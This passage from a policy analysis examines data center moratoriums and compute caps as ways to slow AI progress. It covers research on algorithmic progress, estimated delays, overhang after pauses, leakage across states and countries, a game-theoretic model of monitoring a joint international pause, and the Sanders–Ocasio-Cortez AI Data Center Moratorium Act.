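Past innovations give some idea of how much compute the experiments need. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, catalogs 36 pretraining improvements used in two strong open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute behind the experiments in each improvement's original paper. About half of the improvements would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute that trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. A limit of eight H100 chips would also have allowed about half. Nine of the 36 took almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, but testing them at scale still required many chips.

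The experiments that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. The 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep without monitoring could repeat them in under two hours, which helps explain why their draft agreement also restricts research.

The count leaves out failed experiments and later tests at scale, so it understates the compute researchers used. But researchers under a cap would economize, so more innovations might still be possible than the count implies. The count also gives the transformer the same weight as a minor adjustment. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the operations used grew about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett projects that the median for this group will reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028 if this trend continues, and thinks caps near that level may then slow progress in methods.

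Some methods, once discovered, help only in large training runs. One study estimated that better methods made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find where those gains came from. They removed newer components from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. After adding estimates for other innovations, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

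The missing gains appeared as the models grew. The advantage of transformers over LSTMs, the older design they replaced, grew from about eightfold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. A 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data also matters more in larger runs. Together, the switch to transformers and this correction give a gain of roughly 1,300-fold when extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute. The other improvements Gundlach and colleagues could account for multiply that gain by only 2.6 in total.

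*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay that builds on this work, shows how such gains can mislead. Suppose the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale. The usual estimation method would then show a tenfold gain from seven years of algorithmic progress, even if nobody had invented anything after 2018. The essay, written by someone with no experience training language models, estimates that real improvements to the core design since 2018 amount to less than a tenfold gain, and attributes much of the remaining progress to better data.

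These results are more encouraging for a training cap than Barnett's. People could keep discovering methods under a low cap, but they would gain less from them, so the cap might stay effective for longer. A small hidden cluster would be less dangerous for the same reason. But Gundlach and colleagues trained models of at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated to much larger ones. They also covered only pretraining up to 2023, not the reinforcement learning behind much of the progress since.

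### From a few hours to several years

The published estimates of delay differ in what they cut and in which milestone they track.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Milestone | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year data center ban in one US state (Narayanan) | 5 to 10 hours | AI progress in general | Nobody builds the blocked sites elsewhere |
| Six-week delay to Anthropic's pretraining run (Lifland) | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Other research continues |
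| 14-day wait before a new model may help with research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks; about 4 weeks | Full automation of AI research; automation of nearly all white-collar work | The wait applies throughout the takeoff |
| 60- to 90-day wait of the same kind (Lifland) | About 2 months; 3.5 to 5 months | The same two | The wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement |
| 15% cap on capabilities research (Larsen and Dean) | About a year | Intelligence explosion | The cap starts in January 2027 |
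| Slower compute growth from about 2028 (Whitfill and colleagues) | 4 years; 7 years | Month-long tasks at 50% reliability; at 80% | No software-only takeoff |

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives the shortest estimate, a delay of five to ten hours from a ban in one state. Such a ban would leave existing data centers running and remove only part of one year's new supply. Even this estimate is too high, because developers would build at least some of the blocked sites in other states. The delay would also vary by state, since a ban in Texas or Virginia would block far more than one in Vermont.

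In the model, a six-week delay to Anthropic's training run delays dangerous capabilities by only days. Staff and AI agents keep improving the methods in the meantime, so the run achieves more once it starts. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates how much dangerous capabilities would be delayed.

A waiting period works differently because it applies to each new generation of models, so the total delay is longer than a single wait. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model for their own research, and Anthropic will try 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both delays are shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped pacing would add, because researchers keep working with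 the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock use the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, so their result doesn't independently confirm Lifland's estimates.

The 15% cap causes a longer delay because it cuts most of a company's research computing and keeps it low. In Larsen and Dean's example, capabilities research starts at 64% of compute, so a fall to 15% is a 4.3-fold reduction. The equations of Whitfill and colleagues allow a rough check. In them, a one-time cut eventually delays everything by the time compute takes to grow back. If the company's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, as the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has, regaining a factor of 4.3 takes 19 months. At fivefold growth it takes 11. Larsen and Dean's rough estimate of a year falls within that range, but it assumes that AI does much of the research, which the equations leave out.

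Slowing the growth of compute delays dangerous capabilities the most because the effect compounds. After one year at 2.5-fold growth instead of fivefold, a company has half the compute it would have had, and after three years an eighth. The four- and seven-year delays also depend on progress being slow enough for the compounding to matter. If AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, a slowdown that begins in 2028 comes too late.

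### Customers before training

A construction moratorium would slow the growth of computing, but some people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI doubt that it would slow the development of dangerous capabilities. A company that can't get more computing may prioritize research and training. Customers would then face higher prices or tighter usage limits while the strongest models kept improving. The public would also have less direct experience of what those models can do.

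Companies can protect their research only for a while by moving computing away from customers. If the company in Larsen and Dean's example cut off every customer, its research compute would rise by only 30%. At 2.5-fold annual growth, that would make up for about three months of lost supply growth. By Epoch AI's figures for 2025, Anthropic could have raised its research compute by two thirds, or about seven months of growth. A company that did this would also lose the income that pays for its research.

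An AI company could keep its research going longer during a freeze by renting chips from weaker rivals or replacing old chips in its existing buildings. A freeze that covered enough of the world for several years would still slow the research eventually, but a one-year freeze might mostly inconvenience customers.

A direct pause on capabilities would stop training first. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with a temporary mandatory halt to improving frontier models, including internal ones. A government could enforce the halt by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference. Customers would then get more computing, but the data centers would use as much electricity as before.

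### When the limit ends

A temporary limit can also create an overhang, a stock of unused chips or methods that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump in capabilities when the pause ends. Critics of pauses argue that such a jump could be more dangerous than steady progress because people would have no experience with the intermediate models.

The size of the jump after a pause depends on what the pause restricts. Suppose chips multiply 2.5-fold a year and methods improve sixfold a year. After two years there is about six times as much computing, and each operation achieves 36 times as much. If the pause forbids anything more capable than today's best model, both gains go unused, and the next run could have about 225 times the effective compute. A cap counted in FLOP leads to a smaller jump, because developers can use better methods in the runs it permits. The gains left for when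 the cap ends are the sixfold increase in chips and any methods that help only in larger runs. Those methods would be the hardest to prepare for, since nobody could have tested them at full scale.

Two years of uninterrupted progress would have produced the same 225-fold increase by the same date. On these assumptions, the pause therefore doesn't make the dangerous model arrive sooner, and it gives people two years without that model. But they lose the chances that gradual progress gives them to find problems in weaker systems first.

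One reply is that a regulator could restart gradually. Raising the ceiling threefold every six months would spread a 225-fold increase over about two and a half years. The restart would take longer if chips and new methods kept accumulating in the meantime. The regulator would also have to keep inspecting data centers after the pause had officially ended, when companies with idle capacity would have the most to gain from moving fast.

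Another reply is to keep limiting the chips. If the stock of computing stays flat during the two years, the potential jump falls from 225-fold to 36-fold. If operators keep installing chips that do 40% more work per joule each year, it falls to about 70-fold. The environmental critics' preferred measure, a moratorium on building and upgrading data centers, has an advantage here because it would stop much of the hardware from piling up. The restart would also be slower, because hardware improvements usually depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that take years, as Chan and colleagues note.

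Limits on chips do much less to slow improvements in methods, which account for most of the jump in this example. Barnett concludes that dramatically slowing progress in algorithms would require other measures besides caps, such as legal restrictions. A moratorium on building data centers would not stop researchers from making discoveries in existing ones.

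## Limits in one place and growth in another

Narayanan's estimate of the delay from a one-year state ban assumes that nobody builds the blocked data centers elsewhere. Leakage is the movement of a restricted activity to a place that doesn't restrict it. A developer turned away by one state may build in another and run the site on its own gas turbines. If one country forbids a model, a developer in another may still build it.

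### What a move changes

Refusing a proposed site protects the people who live near it from exhaust and competition for water, wherever the developer goes next. People near the new site may face these harms instead, though fewer people would be affected if it is a remote ranch rather than the edge of a city like Memphis.

Carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so the result depends on the power supply at the new site. Suppose a state with fairly clean electricity, at 0.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, refuses a 100-megawatt data center. In a year at full power the site would have emitted about 175,000 tonnes. If the developer builds it beside gas turbines in another state, at the earlier figure of 0.4 tonnes, it emits about 350,000. For a large number of refusals,

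saving = electricity refused × (home emissions rate − share that moves × emissions rate elsewhere)

With these figures, the refusals reduce world emissions only if fewer than half of the projects move elsewhere. If the new sites run on coal and emit one tonne per megawatt-hour, that threshold falls to one project in five.

A dangerous model is equally dangerous wherever a developer trains it, so moving the training run delays the danger only by the time the move takes. Limits that cover only some countries also do less to reduce this danger than to reduce emissions. If nine countries in ten stopped building data centers and some of the work moved to the others, emissions would still fall, but one large site in any of the remaining countries would be enough to train the model.

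A company that moves between US states is still subject to federal law, but one that moves abroad may escape the government that wanted the limit. The federal bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez pairs its moratorium with export controls.

### Maine, New York and Texas

In April 2026, Maine's House passed LD 307, a bill to halt construction of large data centers until November 2027 and create a council to evaluate new proposals. *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, links bills of this kind to worries about the environment, household energy costs and local jobs. The full legislature approved the bill, but the governor vetoed it because it didn't exempt one project with strong community support, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts*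 (Scott, 2026) reports that Maine had only 8 data centers in February 2026, compared with 134 in New York, 407 in Texas and 570 in Virginia, so a ban there would probably have displaced very little.

New York became the first state to impose a statewide pause on July 14, when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the state to stop issuing discretionary environmental permits for data centers able to draw 50 megawatts or more. King's *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026) reports that she cited rising utility bills and the depletion of natural resources. The pause lasts until officials finish studying the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and host communities. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out that the order sets no deadline.

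The order also covers expansions, except for projects whose applications were already complete. Local permitting continues, and sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research are exempt, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*. The legislature had passed a stricter bill in June, with a 20-megawatt threshold, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). Neither threshold would prevent a large training run. Under the earlier example's assumptions, a 49-megawatt site could finish 10^26 FLOP in about 59 days, and a 19-megawatt site in about five months.

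On August 3, Texas Governor Greg Abbott told regulators to audit every data center seeking a grid connection before any project could move forward. Requests to connect had reached 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record peak demand, and about 90% of the new requests were for data centers, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Abbott cited grid reliability and residents' safety and quality of life. The audit covers each project's subsidies, power, water, owners and effects on neighbors.

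Many of those requests were speculative. In *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*, an essay against moratoriums, Depp (2026) notes that only 28 of 377 companies answered a state survey about their plans. A freeze on 474 gigawatts of requests therefore blocks far less computing than that figure suggests.

In September, Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) describes this as one of a series of escalating moves before November's election. Two watchdog groups then counted 35 permitting actions in the weeks after Abbott ordered a moratorium (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). The state's environmental agency replied that it was complying (Foxhall, 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*). By mid-November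 the agency was reviewing permits again (Scripps News, 2026, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*), so that part of the pause lasted about two months. The grid operator had aimed to finish its audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*).

### Little sign of projects moving so far

Opponents of these measures are confident that developers will build elsewhere. Depp writes that a refused facility "simply goes elsewhere", and Schrager, in *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums*, expects that if one state doesn't build data centers, another will. Their economic reasoning about demand is plausible, but neither cites a count of projects that have moved.

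The best evidence so far concerns delay. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked planned projects one by one against more than 300 local moratoriums, as Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reported in October. About 21 gigawatts of planned capacity lay in the affected areas, but the moratoriums were likely to delay only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts. The rest escaped because the rules missed the site, the permit or the timeline. SemiAnalysis expects 38 gigawatts to come online in 2027. (The count leaves out Texas's pause on environmental permits. It also measures delay, so it could miss a project that moved early and lost no time.)

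A developer has no reason to move a project that the rules don't affect. Stricter measures might cause more leakage, unless so many places adopt them that developers have few alternatives. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, although governors and legislators were hesitant to follow New York. Oregon's governor has since asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits, and a Virginia senator has proposed a three-year statewide moratorium (DCD, *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*).

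Developers can also avoid a limit without changing states. Texas's grid freeze exempted projects that bring their own power, according to TechSpot, and this exemption rewards developers for installing gas turbines. The state's agriculture commissioner called the order "all hat and no cattle". Gas plants need air permits, so the wider pause in September could have closed this route if it had lasted.

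Hester (2026) describes a ranch in Pecos County, Texas, where the state has authorized 7.65 gigawatts of gas-fired generation for data centers. Running at full power all year, the plant would produce 67 terawatt-hours, about a seventh of what the world's data centers used in 2025, and emit some 27 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The actual figures would be lower because the developer also plans solar panels and batteries. Texas authorized the plant before the August freeze, so the freeze didn't cause it. SemiAnalysis' *US Grid Constraints Towards 40GW* forecasts that on-site power will supply well over half of new US data centers from 2028, mainly because the grid is growing too slowly. A freeze on grid connections would add to the pressure to generate power on-site.

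Companies were already building abroad before these state measures. OpenAI is developing a $30 billion site in the United Arab Emirates, where energy is cheap and regulation is light. But the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights recounts that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Emirates and Bahrain in March, and the region now looks like a less reliable place to avoid American permit rules.

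### When one country pauses and a rival does not

Knowledge can cross borders even when data centers don't. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower improves through its own research and through diffusion, meaning the spread of knowledge from the leader:

follower's monthly progress = own research + 0.106 × gap

The gap starts at about 0.058 on a scale from 0, where AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the first month, the follower gains about 0.006 from diffusion and 0.0014 from its own research, so diffusion accounts for 81% of its progress.

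If the leader stops, the follower takes 12 months to catch up. It would take less than eight months at its initial pace, but diffusion slows as the gap closes because the follower has less left to copy. The leader can therefore pause alone for longer than its six-month lead without being overtaken, but not indefinitely.

The pause may not reduce the worldwide danger much. In this scenario, two countries are racing, and the leader pauses for 12 months while continuing safety research. If the first country to finish can end the danger from both programs, the pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% at full speed to 29%. If the follower's program runs to completion anyway, leakage matters much more, and the pause only lowers the chance from 99% to 94%.

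### Why a joint pause gets harder to keep

Gan then supposes that both countries stop improving their models but continue safety research. The gap between them stays the same, but both keep installing chips. Compute doubles every six months, so research compute quadruples each year, which only doubles the pace of research. A follower that cheats in the second year starts just as far behind as one that cheats on the first day, but its research is faster, so the leader has less time to notice and restart.

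Gan sets each country's payoff at 2.5 for keeping the agreement, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1.0 for an open race. If a cheating country is caught in time, the open race follows and it gets 1.0. If the chance of being caught is p, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average, which equals the payoff for keeping the agreement when p is about 32%. The shorter the window for catching a cheater, the more intensive the monitoring must be to keep that chance at 32%. Neither country will accept monitoring that lowers its payoff by more than 1.5, its gain from cooperating instead of racing.

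| Month of the pause | Time left to answer a secret advance | Monitoring cost for each country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 |

The cost passes 1.5 at month 18.9, when the window shrinks to 6.89 months. Until then, cooperation is supportable, meaning each country does at least as well by joining and complying as by refusing or cheating. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation is supportable until month 31.8. By then the planned 36-month pause is so close to its end that the leader would restart before a cheating follower could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement never starts.

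These dates depend on assumed inputs rather than estimates. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration. Changing these inputs can change the dates substantially. A two-month delay in restarting moves the limit from month 18.9 to month 10.9. If the follower has as much compute as the leader and relies only on its own research, no agreement is supportable at the baseline monitoring cost. The payoffs also assume milder risks than the rest of the scenario does. With the scenario's own risks, cooperation is supportable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

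Deterrence also doesn't guarantee safety, because a country that cheats despite a 32% chance of being caught succeeds 68% of the time. Gan treats a temporary lead over the paused rival as decisive, but in the baseline scenario, a leader that ignored the cheating and waited out the full 36 months would still reach the top of the scale first.

### A freeze on new capacity could buy time

If compute growth shortens the window, slower growth should keep it open longer. Gan finds that the limit falls from month 18.9 to month 10.9 if compute doubles every three months instead of six. It is an inference from the model, not one of its published results, that a verified freeze on new capacity would make a safety agreement last longer. Putting slower growth rates into Gan's equation, with its other values unchanged, gives roughly these windows:

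| Compute growth during the pause | Window at the start | Window at month 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Doubles every 12 months | 13 months | 9 months |
| Grows 40% a year | 14 months | 12 months |
| None | 15 months | 15 months |

The 40% row represents a freeze on data center electricity that still lets operators replace old chips with more efficient ones. Its window stays much longer than the 6.89 months needed for cooperation. The same rule could give environmental critics their limit on electricity use and give people who want a safety agreement more time to respond to cheating.

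But the freeze has to bind the country that might cheat. The follower's compute determines how quickly it catches up, so an American moratorium would not slow China at all if China kept building. State measures like New York's are even further from what the model requires. Better training methods developed outside the paused programs could also shorten the window without any new chips.

### Small, private and foreign sites

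A freeze could also make an agreement harder to verify if it pushed computing into places that inspectors struggle to find or enter. Gan's example, the joint pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, relies on inspectors to count chips, audit data centers and confine training to audited clusters. Their work is easier when most of the chips are in a few very large sites.

Thresholds give developers a reason to split up large sites. About 25 sites of 49 megawatts each, just under New York's limit, would match the 1,200 megawatts planned for Stargate Abilene. Each would still be big enough for a large training run, so inspectors could not safely ignore any of them.

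The effect on an agreement depends on how much the extra inspections cost. If they raised monitoring costs by 30%, the necessary window would grow from 6.89 months to about nine. Cooperation would then fail around month 11 under Gan's baseline growth, but it would last past month 24 if compute doubled only once a year, so the freeze would still be worthwhile. If monitoring costs rose by about three quarters, the necessary window would exceed the 12 months that Gan separately assumes the follower has to answer a secret advance by the leader. Cooperation would then fail from the start, even under a complete freeze, because the freeze wouldn't give the follower more time.

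Off-grid power makes some sites harder to trace. In its audit, Texas asks for electricity use, on-site generation and ownership, which would help an inspector look for undeclared chips. A data center that never applies for a grid connection can stay out of that record. A very large one would still be hard to hide; Hester describes another Texas project with permission for 90 gas turbines. A site in a country outside the agreement is a more serious problem, because inspectors may have no right to enter it even if they know where it is.

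So far, developers seem to be building larger sites. Scott cites an industry prediction that the average US data center will grow from 40 megawatts in 2025 to 60 in 2028.

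## The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez data center bill

The clearest attempt to address both concerns in one law is a federal bill from Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York. On March 25, 2026, Sanders introduced S. 4214, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). In June, Ocasio-Cortez introduced a companion with the same conditions, H.R. 9442, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The bills would halt the construction of AI data centers nationwide until Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs and the environment, and would keep American chips out of AI projects in countries without such laws.

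The bill opens with 16 examples meant to show why Congress should act. Six are executives' predictions that AI will automate jobs, or their plans to automate them. Another is an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that AI has a 10 to 20% chance of wiping out humanity. Only one example concerns resources. It describes a data center that Mark Zuckerberg is building in Louisiana, which will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans. The sponsors also quote a 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the bill restricts buildings and chips, not training.

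### What would have to stop

The bill counts a site as an "artificial intelligence data center" if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. A site also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or racks that can take at least 20 kilowatts each. The 20-kilowatt threshold separates racks of AI chips from ordinary ones fairly well, but the definition would also cover a large, liquid-cooled computing center that did no AI work.

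Developers would find this definition harder to avoid than New York's 50-megawatt threshold. Connected or adjacent sites under common ownership count as one, so two 15-megawatt buildings side by side would together exceed the limit. A developer could still spread its chips over separate small sites, but any site that ran AI at scale would count, whatever its power use.

Under the ban, work to build new data centers or upgrade existing ones may not "commence or proceed". Because work already under way could not proceed, the ban would stop half-finished projects, which most local moratoriums leave alone. The local measures that SemiAnalysis checked were likely to delay only three projects, whereas a federal halt could block most of the new American capacity due in 2027.

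The bill doesn't define upgrading either. It treats server racks as part of a data center, so replacing old racks with newer ones would probably count as upgrading. If the bill barred such replacements, American computing capacity would stay roughly flat or shrink as chips wore out. If operators could still replace their chips, capacity could grow by around 40% a year on the same electricity. Either way, xAI's turbines in Memphis could keep running, and developers could train models of any size on the chips they already had.

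### What the conditions mean in practice

The ban ends only after Congress passes one or more laws that together meet a long list of conditions. The table shows the main ones.

| What the laws must ensure | What officials could check | What the bill leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Federal approval of AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and don't threaten health, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity" | Whether a product has approval | Which agency decides, by what tests, and how much risk is acceptable |
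| Policies to prevent job displacement, and a share of AI companies' wealth for the public | Layoffs and payments, roughly | How many lost jobs are too many, and how large the share should be |
| No increase in consumers' electricity or utility bills | Bills, though the data center's part in them is hard to isolate | The area and period to compare |
| No worsening of climate change and no harm to the environment | Emissions, water use, air quality | How much harm counts |
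| Power for affected communities to approve or reject a site | Local votes or council decisions | Who counts as affected |
| No government subsidies | Grants and tax breaks | Little |
| Union jobs with strong labor standards | Wages and contracts | Little |

Read literally, the environmental condition is too strict for any data center to meet, because even a site running on new solar power needs mines, chip factories and land. A later Congress would have to replace it with an achievable condition, such as a requirement for new clean power. The condition would also apply only to data centers built or upgraded after the ban ends, so a site already polluting its neighborhood could continue.

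Advocates concerned about catastrophic risk would find a different gap in the approval condition, because it applies only when companies want to release a product. A company could train a dangerous model and use it internally for months, perhaps to help build the next one, without releasing anything. The condition addresses harmful consumer products better than it addresses AI that speeds up AI research. A later law could go further, but the bill doesn't require it to.

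The bill's reporting rules would also be much more useful to people concerned about environmental harm than to those concerned about catastrophic risk. The energy secretary would publish quarterly reports on every AI data center, covering water, energy, greenhouse gases, noise, cooling chemicals, wages and subsidies, among other things. The secretary could issue subpoenas and inspect sites to check the figures. None of the eleven required items concerns the number of chips, the operations they perform or the models that companies train. The electricity figures would allow a rough estimate of computing, but would not show whether a site was training a new model or answering customers' questions.

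### Could Congress satisfy only one side?

The bill joins its conditions on AI products, workers and data centers with the word "and", so the moratorium would end only when all of them were met. If Congress required every new data center to bring its own clean power and pay its full grid costs, but failed to agree on federal approval of AI products, the moratorium would continue even for a site that met every environmental requirement. It would also continue if Congress created an approval agency but did nothing about emissions.

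This arrangement gives each group some protection against the other leaving early. It also ties both groups to demands they may not share. A data center with clean power and a government-approved model would have to wait until Congress had dealt with job displacement, which could take far longer.

But the protection is weak, because a later Congress can amend or repeal the law. The ban ends when a new law expressly terminates it, so Congress itself decides whether the conditions have been met. If a majority cared only about electricity bills and pollution, it could pass rules on those subjects and add a sentence ending the ban. Catastrophic-risk advocates would then have to win the argument over AI safety without the environmental critics who had helped them get the ban.

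People who fear a catastrophe also have reason to worry about delay. The bill does not require federal review of AI products during the moratorium. If Congress deadlocked for two years, developers could keep improving their training methods and get far more from their existing chips.

### Chips for other countries

The sponsors address leakage abroad with an export rule. From the day the bill became law, the commerce secretary would have to ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training or running AI models at scale elsewhere. The ban would apply to any country without laws comparable to those the bill demands from Congress. It would also cover transfers within such a country, so a foreign company that already owned American chips could not sell them to an AI developer in the same country.

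At first, probably no country would qualify. A government would need laws on AI approval, job displacement and data centers, and the United States would not yet have passed the laws against which to compare them. American chip companies could then not sell to new AI data centers at home or to most of those abroad. OpenAI's planned site in the United Arab Emirates, for example, would lose its supply of American chips unless the Emirates passed such laws.

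This may be the most valuable part of the bill for advocates concerned about catastrophic risk, because it could slow the growth of computing well beyond the United States. The sponsors' summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), describes its purpose as promoting "global AI safety coordination" and mentions "existential risks", a phrase that doesn't appear in the bill. But the rule wouldn't stop China from making its own chips or selling them to countries that could no longer buy American ones.

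### Different reasons for supporting it

Sanders puts the most weight on the danger to humanity. At the launch he called AI "literally an existential threat to the existence of the human race", according to NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*. His bill quotes the open letter's question about whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization". The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) presents the export ban as a way to stop a race to build "an AI that destroys the planet". But he talks about jobs at least as much. His office earlier published a report finding that AI could replace up to 97 million jobs in ten years, and in February he traveled to California to discuss the effects on workers with technology leaders.

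Ocasio-Cortez starts from harms that people already experience. She names sexually explicit deepfakes of women and children, data centers that raise electricity bills, and immigration officers who use AI for surveillance. She too speaks of "existential harm", but to "our society", and none of her examples involve losing control of an AI system.

The two offices summarize the same approval condition differently. Sanders's summary includes the threat to "the future of humanity". In June, the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez replaced those words with "long-term economic and social stability" in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The House bill itself keeps the original phrase, so supporters can promote the same text to two audiences without changing what it requires.

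Sanders introduced the Senate bill alone. Nine House Democrats joined Ocasio-Cortez as cosponsors: André Carson of Indiana, Steve Cohen of Tennessee, Jesús "Chuy" García of Illinois, Dan Goldman of New York, Adelita Grijalva of Arizona, Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, Terri Sewell of Alabama, Rashida Tlaib of Michigan and Bonnie Watson Coleman of New Jersey. Sewell's reasons are mostly local. *Rep. Sewell Cosponsors Legislation to Pause AI Data Center Construction* (2026), from her office, cites workers, communities, consumers and natural resources, particularly the demand for water, a concern in her district.

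The American Association of University Professors has endorsed the bill and says a national nurses' union has too. The professors object to universities signing costly contracts with AI companies, and they fear job losses, heavier workloads and the theft of intellectual property. They also call the expansion of data centers an environmental and democratic crisis, because data centers use so much energy and water and give a few companies more power over knowledge. They repeat the sponsors' phrase about "the safety of local communities and humanity" but don't discuss how AI might endanger humanity.

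The Democratic Coalition, a political group, runs a letter campaign called *Tell Congress* in support of the bill. In November, the environmental group Food & Water Watch hosted lawmakers who urged its passage. The group had already organized a letter from more than 520 groups calling for a nationwide moratorium (*500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium*, 2026).

The sponsors and these groups have announced no endorsements from catastrophic-risk organizations. The bill quotes people who share that concern, but quoting them doesn't show that they support it. Elon Musk, for instance, signed the 2023 letter, but he heads xAI, whose construction projects the bill would halt. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said they would support slowing down if other countries did the same, but the moratorium would take effect whether or not other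 countries joined.

### Objections and replies

Brookings argues that moratoriums are no substitute for oversight. They may calm local opposition for a while, but companies will still want more computing, and communities will still need reliable information, protection from higher bills and some way to hold developers to their promises. Most of this argument concerns state and local measures. The federal bill partly addresses it by requiring public reports and keeping the ban in place until Congress passes new laws. That condition gives the industry a strong reason to negotiate. Opponents of AI regulation who can block both the new laws and the end of the moratorium have less reason to do so, and the result could be a long pause with very little oversight.

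Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* makes a related objection from the left, that moratoriums use local opposition and red tape to deprive AI of energy but don't give the public control over how companies develop it. The essay calls a moratorium a strategic blunder that would probably worsen the concentration of wealth it is supposed to prevent. For instance, a moratorium could let companies that already own data centers charge more for computing, since newcomers could not build any.

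The sponsors can reply that they want affected communities to decide on new sites and AI companies to share their wealth. Sanders also says a moratorium would give people time to defend democracy. But these benefits depend on laws that Congress might not pass for years, while existing companies would profit from scarcity immediately. Even a community with the power to reject a data center would have no say over the models a company trains there.

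Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said that a moratorium "would be idiocy" because China would move faster. The export ban partly addresses this concern because it would also deny American chips to Chinese AI developers. American companies could also keep training on their existing chips. In Gan's illustrative model, even a leader that stops completely stays ahead for a while, so a leader that keeps working should stay ahead longer. Warner's objection becomes stronger the longer the freeze lasts, since the American lead could disappear after several years in which China kept building and the United States did not. The sponsors' only plan for bringing China into the freeze is to withhold chips.

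The same problem applies to emissions. If some of the blocked American computing moved to China's coal-heavy grid, or customers switched to Chinese services, part of the saving would disappear.

The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned that a moratorium would limit internet capacity and slow critical services, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Existing sites would keep running, so the effect would build gradually. But the warning is partly fair, because the bill would cover large, liquid-cooled sites even if they do no AI work. The sponsors could fix this by exempting other kinds of computing.

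Some critics accept the complaint about costs but want a narrower remedy. The economist Matt Hasan told Newsweek, in *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), that a nationwide halt would be "blunt and economically costly", and that developers should instead pay the extra costs of power generation and transmission. This may well be better than a moratorium for someone worried about electricity bills, but it would do nothing about dangerous models.

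### The bill after the November elections

When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced the bill, the Associated Press judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber (PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026). By July it still had few supporters in Congress (Siegel and Portuondo's *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, 2026), and the House Energy and Commerce Committee was preparing to vote on other data center legislation. The House version was still in that committee in late August (LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

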